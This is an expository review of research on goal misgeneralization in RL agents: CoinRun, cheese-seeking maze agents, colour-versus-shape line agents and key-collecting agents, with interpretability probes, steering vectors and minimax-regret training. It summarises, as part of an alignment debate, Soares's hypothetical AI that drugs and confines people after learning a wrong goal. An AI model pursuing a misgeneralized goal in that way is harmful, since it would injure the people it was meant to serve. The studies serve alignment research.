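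Hilton and colleagues' own theory would roughly predict a muddled coin detector. They proposed that networks form recognizable features only for things that vary in training, though they regard this as highly unproven. An agent whose training never varied the coin's position doesn't need a detector that works for a coin anywhere else. When the researchers trained agents on only 100 levels, they could make little sense of the features, and the critic seemed to have memorized how many steps remained.

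The earlier result, that the coin has a positive share of the estimate in an ordinary level, also doesn't show how the coin alone would affect the estimate. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. As Hilton and colleagues point out, the network can produce that rise by adding 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall, or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall. Both solutions work equally well in training because the coin and the wall always appear together.

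In his comment on the post, Hilton raised two further problems with the method. jbkjr and Langosco had used the moved-coin levels both to pick the features and to calculate their influence, so they might have missed a coin feature whose influence had weakened. He suggested picking the features in ordinary levels and then tracking them in the moved-coin levels. He also warned against labelling features by the images that activate them most, because a feature that gives coins only a small weight may still have a coin in nearly all of those images.

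### Lower part or upper part

If the coin feature contributes less to the estimate after the coin has moved, the lower part of the network (between the image and the feature) may be responding less to the coin, or the upper part (between the feature and the output) may be giving that response less weight. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of both, and suggested checking this next.

The attribution formula shows how one would do that. Suppose the coin feature responds with a strength of 4 when the coin is in its usual place, and each unit of response adds 1 point to the estimate, so the coin contributes 4 points. After the coin is moved, it contributes only 1. The response may have fallen to 1 while each unit still adds 1 point, which would mean the network partly fails to detect the coin. Or the response may still be 4 while each unit adds only a quarter of a point, which would mean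 the network detects the coin as well as before but gives it less weight in the estimate. Attribution is the product of these two factors and is the same in both cases, but a researcher can record the factors separately because the calculation uses both.

That makes much of the question about perception and goal measurable, although the division is not perfect. The upper part of the network still contains two convolutional layers, which may do some recognition. If one of them combines "coin" and "wall" into "end of level", a coin by itself will count for less in the upper part, for reasons of perception as much as value. Repeating the measurement at several layers would help locate where this happens. The measurement would also have to be done for the policy, since the critic and the policy can disagree in CoinRun. The method works for any output, so one could measure how much the coin contributes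 to the probability of turning left.

Nobody seems to have published this measurement for CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues' comparison of 950 images with and without a coin comes closest, but it gives only the coin's total effect on the critic. That effect is a product of two factors, so an effect of zero wouldn't show which factor is zero.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, reports layer-by-layer measurements for a different game, in which an agent collects keys and a gem in a maze. The agent's five-layer visual network is modelled on Hilton and colleagues'. Probes trained on each layer identified the object the agent was currently pursuing with 96.6 per cent accuracy at the second layer tested and 99.3 per cent at the third. Accuracy then fell to 76.8 per cent just before the output and to chance at the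 output itself.

These figures help interpret a result from Trinh and colleagues, who trained a helper on a CoinRun agent's activity just before the output and apparently found no coin there. In an agent that pursues its targets, that layer still holds much information about them. The lack of a coin signal is therefore a reasonable sign that the CoinRun agent wasn't pursuing the coin, but it doesn't show that the agent never detected one. Probes can also miss things, as when they failed to read the key-collecting agent's direction of travel from its output layer, although that layer determines the next move.

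*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) finds a similar decline in an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. Probes for cheese at one spot scored about 99 per cent or higher at the outputs of the main convolutional blocks, 81 per cent at the policy's output and under 3 per cent at the critic's. The critic outputs a single number, so it could hardly have preserved a location. Neither of these agents was trained to confuse its target with something else, so the results indicate where target information is normally found but don't test Hilton's two explanations.

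Work on instruction-following robots comes nearer to such a test. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examines two vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a verbal instruction and output movements. The robots did not reliably go for the object named in the instruction, but simple probes identified that object almost perfectly from the models' internal activity, both before and after further training. The failure must therefore arise somewhere after that point. But the probes read the activity at the positions of the instruction's words, so they show that the models had encoded the request, not that the models had located the object on the table.

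## The maze agent that registers the cheese and goes to the corner

In one maze-solving agent, researchers have found internal activity that tracks the intended target itself, a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to steer a mouse to the cheese through randomly generated mazes. Reaching it gave 10 points and ended the episode. Like the CoinRun agent, this one had no memory, but it saw the whole maze at once. In the simplest version of the experiment, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When they then put the cheese in random places, the agent still went to the top right corner.

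The researchers also trained agents with the cheese in a random free square within a top-right region of varying size. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but agents still used location as a cue unless the region was quite large. This was somewhat surprising, because the corner is an unreliable guide when the cheese is usually a few squares away.

The size of the region also determines what an agent has to see. If the cheese is always in the exact corner, a policy that goes there never needs to detect cheese. If the region is five squares wide, the cheese can be in any of up to 25 squares, and the agent has to locate it at least for the last few steps. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, mainly studied an agent trained with a five-square-wide region. Their findings may not apply to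 agents trained with a fixed corner. The agents trained with regions one or two squares wide never went for cheese well away from the corner.

### Which mazes end in cheese

The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner often start out the same and then split at a junction, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these. In the rest, it often went to the corner, and in some it reached neither place.

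So this agent doesn't ignore cheese in general. Mini and colleagues wanted to know whether features of the maze determined when it did. They used logistic regression, which here estimates the probability p of reaching the cheese from three distances:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ − b₁A − b₂B − b₃C

A is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square. B is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and C is the straight-line distance between the same two points. The fitted values of b₁, b₂ and b₃ were all positive, so the agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of the distances was larger. The formula correctly predicted 82.4 per cent of outcomes in mazes held back from the fitting, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

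The effect of C is odd for an agent trained to collect reward quickly. Cheese just behind a wall may be two squares away in a straight line but thirty steps away through the maze, and only the number of steps delays the reward. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby triggers pursuit. But the evidence for C's effect is weaker than the evidence for the other two. B and C are closely correlated (0.89), and leaving C out lowers the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. In a smaller check on 13 agents trained with regions of different sizes, A and B had the expected effect in all 13, and C had it in nine.

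A matters most, and accuracy falls to 75.9 per cent without it. Cheese attracts the agent more strongly the closer the cheese is to where it used to be, even in mazes where reaching it means leaving the route to the corner.

### Channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, inspected the channels by eye, and found eleven in which activity moved with the cheese. One of these, channel 55, had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere.

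A channel could follow the cheese without affecting what the agent does, so the researchers replaced the activity of the eleven channels in one maze with activity recorded in another. If the channels matter because they carry the location of the cheese, the swap should make little difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and more when it is not. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most probable move at the decision square changed in 11 per cent of cases when the location was the same and in 40 per cent when it was different.

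They also changed a single number in channel 55, out of 32,768 in the layer, to a large positive value. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze, although there was nothing there, and passed up the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the direct path to each possible target and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent gave to the correct moves:

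P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

Here πᵢ is the probability of the correct move at step i, and t is the number of steps. In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, the average of P over all targets was 0.647 when only channel 55 was edited and 0.695 when all eleven channels were edited. These are averages per step, so an agent that made each correct move with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1 per cent of the time. The edit worked best for targets near the route to the top right corner, and putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit. The network must therefore track cheese in other ways besides these eleven channels.

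The team described its discovery as a "motivational API", a set of controls for the agent's motives, in an earlier post that shares the paper's title, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023). One reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motive rather than as the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The belief interpretation seems better. Changing the channel changes where the agent goes, much as moving the cheese would, and there is no sign that it changes what the agent is after. If this interpretation is right, the edited agent has a mistaken target, because it registers cheese on an empty square and goes there to get it.

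Unlike the maze agent, the key-collecting agent in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* did not develop specialised channels. Regions of strongly negative activity indicate its next target.

### Is the cheese ignored?

The eleven channels are good evidence against the reading that the agent doesn't see the cheese, because they respond to cheese far from the training region and the agent's behaviour depends on them. No one has shown this much for the coin in CoinRun.

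The edits that failed to redirect the agent are even more informative than those that succeeded. When the agent ignores real cheese in the bottom right, it might not have detected it. But when researchers put the signal for cheese into the network themselves, they know the signal is there. In most examples where they swapped in activity from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the agent still went to the top right. It also sometimes ignored the location marked by the edit to channel 55. In these cases at least, the fault must lie after the layer that registers the cheese.

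An experiment with a "cheese vector" supports the same conclusion. The team computed the vector by recording the layer's activity with the mouse at the start of a maze, once with the cheese and once without, and taking the difference. Subtracting it throughout a run made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese in a set of 100 mazes. Adding it had no effect. Peli Grietzer suggested that adding the vector is like adding a signal that there is definitely cheese in a place where the network already detects cheese perfectly well. If the agent had been passing the cheese by because the signal was too faint, strengthening the signal should have made it turn towards the cheese more often.

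Subtracting the vector probably makes the agent blind to cheese in one place rather than removing its desire for cheese. In several mazes the agent then behaved exactly as it did when there was no cheese, though in a few it did not. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first, whereas an agent that had lost interest in cheese should ignore it everywhere.

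The ignored-target reading has limits, because the eleven channels carry more than the cheese's location. The swap test changed some moves even when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Averaged over every square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the agent's move probabilities by 1.26 per cent when the cheese could be anywhere in the other maze, and by 0.88 per cent when it was in the same place. For eleven channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. Mini and colleagues admit that this is weaker than they expected. The average may understate the importance of the cheese's location, since it includes many squares in corridors, where there is little to decide.

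The effect of nearness is another complication. The agent sees the whole maze, so distant cheese looks no smaller than nearby cheese. But the later layers also work by combining neighbouring parts of the map, and they may be worse at relating the mouse's position to that of distant cheese. The agent would then register distant cheese halfway through the network but be unable to use that information to choose a move. If perceiving something requires that the rest of the system can use the signal, as seemed reasonable for the agent with the edited saw detector, this would be partly a failure of perception.

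That explanation can't easily account for why cheese loses its attraction as it gets farther from the corner, because this distance doesn't depend on where the mouse is. The agent fetches cheese from outside the training region in most mazes, so its later layers clearly haven't learned to pass on only the cheese signals that come from the top right. When this agent goes to the corner, it has probably registered the cheese and given it too little weight. A good further test would be to compare the channels' response in mazes where the agent fetches the cheese with their response in mazes where it doesn't.

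### One wrong concept or several drives

Mini and colleagues describe the agent as having several goals that depend on context. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, prompted a dispute about whether such an agent has "misgeneralized" a goal. Soares describes two AI systems that both tell people jokes and buy them flowers during training. The first cares about "making people happy", but its concept of happiness is wrong, and once it is more capable it locks everyone in cells and pumps them full of opiates. The second never cared about happiness. It had other drives, such as for energy and memory, which happened to balance in training in a way that made people happy but no longer do so in new conditions.

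Soares argues that these problems need different solutions. Designers have to make the first system's concept match theirs even in extreme cases, whereas they have to get the second system to care about one thing in particular. He thinks "misgeneralization" is a misleading name for both problems, but especially for the second. Primates that invent condoms, for example, never had a concept of genetic fitness guiding what they did, so they have not stretched one too far. He also worries that people who merge the two problems will expect smarter systems to solve them, when a smarter system would better understand what people mean by happiness but wouldn't necessarily care about it.

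Several people disagreed in the comments. One argued that the first problem is a special case of the second, since in both the system ends up with the wrong goal. On this view, a single wrong goal differs from many small desires only in degree, and what counts as "one goal" depends on the concepts used to describe it. Another commenter thought that only the second problem was misgeneralization. If the reward was for making people happy and the drugged people count as happy, the first system is still doing well on its training objective, and the designers specified that objective badly.

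Others defended the term as a description of behaviour. An observer can ascribe a behavioural goal to a system to predict what it does, without making any claim about what goes on inside, and many such goals fit the same training behaviour. Another objection was that "misgeneralization" implies a natural, correct way to generalize. The reply was that the term is no different from programmers saying their software "did the wrong thing" when it departs from what they had in mind. A co-author of the paper quoted the formal definition by Langosco and colleagues and called it flawed in many ways, one being that an agent's inner goal may concern things the reward function doesn't cover at all.

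The maze agent looks more like Soares's second system. Mini and colleagues made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version of it that had a path reaching farther into the corner. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner. In one example, they also subtracted the cheese vector and got both effects at once. If the agent had a single wrong concept, such as "cheese near the top right", we wouldn't expect researchers to be able to adjust two influences separately. That concept also wouldn't explain why the agent heads for the top right when the maze has no cheese.

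Two drives don't fully explain the agent's behavior either. Subtracting the top-right vector did not weaken the pull of the corner. The team had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first treated mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. The earlier post calls this a mistake and describes the agent's goals as richer than a combination of the two. Unlike Soares's primates, the agent has an internal signal for the intended target, and it follows that signal in most mazes.

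The commenters are right that the behavioural definition doesn't need Soares's distinction, because an agent with one warped concept and an agent with two competing pulls could take the same routes through every maze. But the distinction matters for repairs. If the maze agent has a roughly correct interest in cheese and a separate pull towards the corner, weakening that pull might be enough to fix the agent. An agent with a single wrong concept would have no correct interest in cheese for such a repair to uncover.

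### Training on the worst mazes

Designers can also try to stop the wrong goal from forming. As with the mug robot, training that maximizes average reward can settle on the wrong goal if scenes that separate the two goals are rare enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved this in the first of their two theorems. Their remedy, minimax regret, is to train the agent to minimize its largest regret (its shortfall from the best possible reward) across all mazes.

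During training, an adversary chooses mazes in which the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to reduce its regret in them. A policy that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but high regret when it is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

Their second theorem rules out this kind of wrong goal under minimax regret, however rare the separating mazes are. If a policy's worst-case regret is within a given tolerance of the lowest possible, its average reward is within that same tolerance of the best possible, whatever mix of mazes it meets at test. This is because an agent that sees the whole maze could in principle act perfectly in every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, and a policy close to that minimum has little regret in any maze.

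The guarantee applies only to mazes the adversary could have chosen, and it assumes the reward is correct in them. It is also weaker when the agent can't see everything relevant, because then even the best policy may have some regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in simple 13-by-13 mazes, where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. The agents' input was a stack of grids, one of which marked only the cheese's location, so they did not have to recognize cheese in a picture. Ordinary training still produced agents that went to the corner until about 10 per cent of the training mazes had the cheese at a random location. All the regret-based methods worked when 1 per cent of the mazes did.

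The best method kept the mazes with the highest regret and made altered copies of them. With exact regret, calculated from the shortest route to the cheese, it worked at every nonzero share of mazes with the cheese away from the corner that the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000. Exact regret is rarely available in practice, so the more realistic version estimated it using the best reward the agent had ever earned in that maze. In the main experiments, the alterations never moved the cheese, so the method could only multiply unusual mazes it had already found. When the researchers let it move the cheese, it succeeded even if the original training mazes all had the cheese in the corner.

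They also tested individual agents with the cheese in 122 different positions in a single maze. Some agents did poorly at certain positions, which the researchers call "blind spots". The input marked the cheese just as clearly in those positions as in the others, so if the agents were blind to it, the blindness arose somewhere inside the network.

Another set of mazes used a visible object, a dish, in place of the corner. The cheese usually lay on the dish, and reaching either ended the episode, so an agent that went to an empty dish lost its chance at the cheese. To encourage the agents to rely on the dish, the researchers marked its location in six identical grids and the cheese's in only one. Ordinary training then needed the cheese and dish to be apart in about 1 per cent of mazes for agents to learn to go for the cheese. With 0.1 per cent, agents gradually stopped going for the dish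 if training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. With still fewer such mazes, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training worked less well than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

When the researchers marked the dish in one grid, all the methods, including ordinary training, were fairly resistant to learning the wrong goal, even when mazes with the cheese and dish apart were rare. Extra copies of that grid made ordinary training much more prone to learning the wrong goal but had little effect on the regret-based methods. Six copies of a grid contain no more information than one, so the agents could have located the cheese as precisely as the dish in every version. The copies probably made the dish easier to learn about, and under ordinary training that was enough to change what the agents went for.

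## Yellow gem or red line: colour against shape

In the cheese mazes, a visible object competed with a place. Langosco and colleagues also ran a version in which colour competed with shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which appeared at a random spot in each maze, so its location gave no clue. At test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, neither of which the agent had met before. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it usually went to the gem. Excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102).

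The agent's choice is less clearly a mistake here than in CoinRun, where the moved coin still gave a reward and an agent that ran past it failed by the game's own rules. Training did not determine the reward for a gem or a red line. As with the mug robot, several rules fit the training equally well: reward yellow things, reward lines, or reward only yellow lines. Under the last rule, neither test object earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. If it was, colour is the cue, and we can ask whether the agent registered the red line and passed it by.

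### Lines that vanished from the image

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause of the agent's choice and found that often only one of the two objects was visible to it. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, this leaves each square two or three pixels wide and an object at most a few coloured pixels. In a sample of 100 mazes, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. The gem's yellow also differed slightly from that of the line used in training, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

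Even an agent with no interest in colour would have favoured the gem under these conditions. Suppose it goes to whichever object it can see, and picks at random when it can see both or neither. It then reaches the gem half the time, plus half the difference in how often the two objects are visible:

0.5 + (0.8 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.65

The observed 89 per cent is well above that, so the vanishing lines can't fully explain the result, but they do make it weaker evidence of a preference. The lines vanished in training too, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned a search rule, such as following the left-hand wall, for mazes where it couldn't see a goal.

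Kim et al. describe a similar imbalance in the pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, named the shape in only 4 per cent of these pictures and the texture in 21 per cent when they could choose from all their usual labels. The standard score does not show how low these rates are because it depends only on the ratio between them. A network that recognizes 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80 and 20 per cent.

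### A simpler maze and a ceiling of 80 per cent

To remove the differences in visibility, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the lines and gems in pure colours and used only mazes of 5 by 5 squares, in which the objects stayed visible after shrinking. They also removed dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. The first agent, trained on a yellow line, again preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

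Most of the experiments used groups of 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number from which the program generates a network's starting weights and its training mazes. Each agent then played the same 1,000 new mazes. The researchers measured skill by the average number of steps an agent took to reach either object. A trained agent needs about 4 steps, compared with about 96 for one that moves at random.

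A competent agent sometimes steps on one object by accident while heading for the other. To find out how often, the researchers put a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze, and the agent stepped on the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time. They therefore treat a score of 80 per cent as full preference for an object.

An agent that can't see the red line and one that sees it but ignores it will both score about 80 per cent for the gem. A score clearly above that suggests that the agent is steering around the line, which it can only do if it detects the line.

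### What a red line looks like in green

The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, with values from 0 to 255. Yellow is a mixture of red and green. On a black background, the objects have these values:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
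| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Black background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can learn to find yellow lines from the red channel, the green channel or both. If it relies on green alone, the yellow gem has a value of 255 and the red line has a value of 0, the same as the background. The agent may go to the gem only because it can't see the red line, though an observer would naturally conclude that it prefers colour to shape. It could even have learned to look for diagonal lines that show up in green.

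A simplified detector shows why training leaves this open. Suppose the network responds to an object by adding up its three values with a weight for each channel:

response = w_R × R + w_G × G + w_B × B

A yellow line produces a signal of 255 × (w_R + w_G), so training on yellow lines constrains only the sum of the red and green weights. Suppose that sum is 1. The red and green weights might be 1 and 0 in one agent, 0 and 1 in a second, and 0.5 each in a third, and all three would respond identically throughout training. At test, the yellow gem produces a signal of 255 in all three agents, while the red line produces 255 in the first, 0 in the second and about 128 in the third. The first agent should therefore be indifferent between the two objects, the second should go to the gem because it gets no signal from the line, and the third should favour the gem because its signal is stronger.

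Real networks combine many such detectors and also respond to shape. Still, the example predicts that an agent that prefers a green line to a red one will also prefer a yellow gem to a red line, because such an agent is probably relying on green.

### Testing the account

Ramanauskas and Şimşek began with textured backgrounds like those in the original game. Of 100 agents trained on a yellow line, most stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Green is no closer to yellow than red is, since each shares one colour channel with it, so a general preference for colour over shape can't explain this shift.

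The simplified detector can't fully explain why some agents chose the green line either. With positive weights, it responds to a yellow gem at least as strongly as to a green line, so it should never favour the line. But in the green channel, a green line looks just like the training line, while a gem has a different shape. The agents that chose the green line were probably responding to shape within the channel they used. Some agents also lost part of their skill in a test with a blue line and a yellow gem. This suggests that shape mattered, since an agent pursuing only yellow could still have gone to the gem.

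The researchers suspected that red and green lines gave different results because of the background textures, whose colours are unevenly spread across the three channels. They trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, and the two lines' results became much more alike. On grey backgrounds, where every line shows up in all three channels, the difference disappeared, but the agents lost much more of their skill.

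On black backgrounds, the researchers could also test the prediction directly. When agents chose between a red line and a green line, about as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. The researchers then used linear regression to predict each agent's choice between the gem and the red line from its choice between the two lines. R² was 0.56, so an agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the supposed preference for colour over shape.

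They had expected a closer fit. Chance can't account for much of the unexplained variation, because with 1,000 mazes per agent, the standard error of a score is at most about 1.6 percentage points. The 80 per cent ceiling may account for some of it, since it would make the relationship nonlinear, but some individual agents also clearly didn't follow the pattern.

Within each group, the agents had the same reward, network design and training procedure, and performed about equally well in training. At test, though, some went to the green line and others to the gem, depending only on the random seed. Langosco and colleagues had seen the preference for the yellow gem in several training runs, and that result holds for most seeds. But a detailed explanation of one agent's choice may not apply to another agent trained the same way.

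### Agents that do not fit

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained Agent-8894, named after its seed, on a yellow line against a black background. It preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. The first preference suggests that it relied mainly on green, but then it should have preferred the gem to the red line. No positive weights in the simplified detector produce this order, because the gem always scores at least as high as either line. The researchers suggest that the agent learned both shape and colour, and that it prefers green but has a stronger preference for lines.

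A whole group of 100 agents trained on a red line against black also behaved unexpectedly. The line shows up only in the red channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no confusion about which channel to use. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and about half pursued the gem. The researchers don't explain why.

Training on red lines may fix the weight for red but leave the weight for green almost unconstrained, since the goal never contains any green. A positive weight for green would make a yellow line more attractive than a red gem, and a negative one would make it less attractive. Another result fits this explanation: when red-trained agents chose between a red line and a green or blue one, they sometimes chose red more than 80 per cent of the time, as if they were avoiding the other line. The researchers suggest that the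 agents may perceive green and blue lines as walls, which would be a perceptual mistake about an obstacle rather than a target.

To look for rarer behaviour, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which has the full value of 255 in all three colour channels. Agent-439 was the only highly competent agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. That only one did so is striking if networks are supposed to put colour before shape, because only the gem had the right colour. However, a yellow line still shows up in two of the three channels, so most agents would have had a good signal from it. Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when both objects were lines in a single pure colour, and it strongly preferred purple lines, which combine red and blue.

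### Which agents saw the line

Some agents prefer green lines to red ones and choose the yellow gem over the red line about 80 per cent of the time. If the designers wanted lines, these agents fit the unseen-target reading, because the network receives the red channel but probably makes little or no use of it. The agents may also have mistaken the gem for their target, since it is as bright in the green channel as the training line. As with the false coin in CoinRun, this counts as an error only if the agent's internal signal stands for lines, not just for bright green patches.

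The ignored-target reading applies only to agents that detect the red line and still go to the gem. The best candidates are the agents that quickly reached a red or green line but had no strong preference between them, because they seem to use both channels. If such an agent mostly chooses the gem over the red line, it is passing up a line it can detect. But the line's signal may be weaker than the gem's, as in the detector with equal weights, so preference may not fully explain this case either. Agent-8894 fits none of the three readings, because it goes to the red line.

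An agent's loss of skill can separate these cases better than its choices can. Agent-1278 and Agent-410, both trained on white lines, very strongly preferred blue ones. When the maze contained only a red line and a green line, Agent-1278 lost its competence, which suggests that it got no usable signal from either. Agent-410 stayed competent, so it must have registered at least one of them, and its preference for blue can't be due to blindness to every other colour. The same method would work for the original question. If a red line were alone in the maze, like the white mug on its own, an agent that couldn't see it would take about 96 steps to find it, and one that saw it and wanted it would take about 4.

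### Why colour is often easier to learn

Even if many of these agents couldn't see the red line, something made it easier for them to base their behaviour on colour channels than on shape. A network can read colour from a single pixel but has to compare several pixels to detect a shape. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the correct label perfectly, then tested them on figures where these cues disagreed. Three types of network nearly always followed colour, and the ranking of the cues hardly varied over ten random starts.

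The researchers also measured how large a network had to be to learn each cue alone. Colour needed about 1,200 adjustable parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They argue that a large network has far more parameter settings that implement a simple rule than a complex one, so training is more likely to arrive at the simple rule. In their experiments, networks that started moderately close to a shape-based solution tended to end up using colour after further training.

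Ease of learning is only one factor. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's availability (how easily a network can extract it) from its predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label). *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a misleading cue rose with its correlation with the correct label.

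Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine the two factors in one formula. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. A rule costs L bits to describe, plus D extra bits for each of the N training examples because its predictions are imperfect:

total cost = L + N × D

A rule based on shape has a higher L than one based on colour. If it also predicts better, it has a lower D, and it becomes the cheaper of the two once

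N > (L_shape − L_colour) / (D_colour − D_shape)

For instance, if shape takes 1,000 more bits to describe than colour but saves a tenth of a bit per example, the classifier should switch to shape after 10,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours and, in some experiments, complicated watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. In the yellow-line mazes, both colour and shape always identify the goal, so using shape saves no bits. If the theory carries over from classifiers to agents, no number of such mazes would make the agent switch from colour to shape.

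Colour also has the advantage of being learned first. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that networks trained on coloured digits picked up the colour almost at once and came to rely mainly on the digit only later. Adding random noise to the images made the networks rely more on colour, while training on smaller batches of examples made them rely on it less. A maze agent already earns the full reward by going to yellow things, so its training does little to shift it from colour to shape.

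### Networks that go by shape

An experiment with textures shows that a network can retain information about an object that a later stage doesn't use. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid textures over small photographs and fed them to pretrained visual networks. They kept the networks fixed and trained only a simple classifier on the outputs. When the textures were unrelated to the objects during training, the classifier named the correct object in 57 per cent of pictures with a misleading texture. When each texture had perfectly matched an object class during training, the classifier named the correct object in only 11 per cent of such pictures and the class matched to the texture in 86 per cent.

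The visual features were the same in both conditions, so the second classifier had the same information about the objects. Its errors are a good example of an ignored target. In the maze agents, however, training also shaped the part of the network that extracts the features, so they may never have learned to detect red lines. In another experiment, Park and colleagues trained entire networks, first with unrelated textures and then with matching ones. After a single pass through the second set of pictures, the networks followed texture in 83 per cent of conflicts, so early training on varied examples gave little lasting protection.

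Systems do not always favour colour and texture over shape, however. Brown and Young's agents followed shape more often than colour. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* reports that a standard image network kept 92 per cent of its accuracy when the researchers removed all colour from photographs, and 80 per cent when they smoothed away texture. It kept only 28 per cent when they cut the pictures into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. A network's reliance on a feature therefore depends heavily on how useful that feature is in its training data, and colour is unusually useful in a maze with one yellow object.

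Models that combine images with language also tend to favour shape. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, showed three such models a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", then asked about a yellow cube. Like the red line and the yellow gem, the new object matched one example in shape and the other in colour. Across this and two similar tasks, the models moderately favoured shape. This preference was stronger in the cube task with pictures than with written descriptions, where the models leaned towards whichever feature was mentioned first.

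Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, asked five models and 30 people how far an object could change before it lost its new name. On a scale from 1 to 7, most models' ratings stayed close to 7 when only the colour changed, though those of one model, Molmo-2, fell below 5. Removing parts of the object lowered ratings much further. People were stricter than the models about shape, and by the middle of the series their average rating was below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. The high ratings after colour changes may partly reflect a tendency to agree. When the researchers showed one model pairs of entirely different objects, it still gave a 6 in 30 per cent of cases.

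## Keys: the object, its colour and its picture in the inventory

The yellow gem and the red line were objects the agent could reach, but in another maze game, Langosco and colleagues saw an agent go after the pictures of keys in its inventory, shown in the corner of the screen. The game, Keys and Chests, is adapted from Heist in the Procgen suite, following a suggestion by Matthew Barnett. Touching a key adds it to the agent's inventory. Touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest gives a reward.

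The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In a maze with K keys and C chests, the agent can open at most this many chests:

min(K, C)

With 5 keys and 10 chests, every key lets the agent open another chest, so it can do very well by collecting all the keys and opening whatever chests it meets on the way. With 10 keys and 5 chests, half the keys are useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all 10 before it opened the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this goal may be easier to learn because the agent succeeds at it more often.

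A commenter on the post by jbkjr and Langosco suggested that the agent's goal might instead be to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. Collecting the keys first would reduce the discounted reward only slightly, since a 50-step detour makes a chest worth only about 5 per cent less if the discount is the same as in CoinRun. But an agent with this goal would open every chest once it had all the keys, and the average reward was much lower at test than in training. This suggests that the agent left chests closed, unless the test mazes had fewer that it could have opened.

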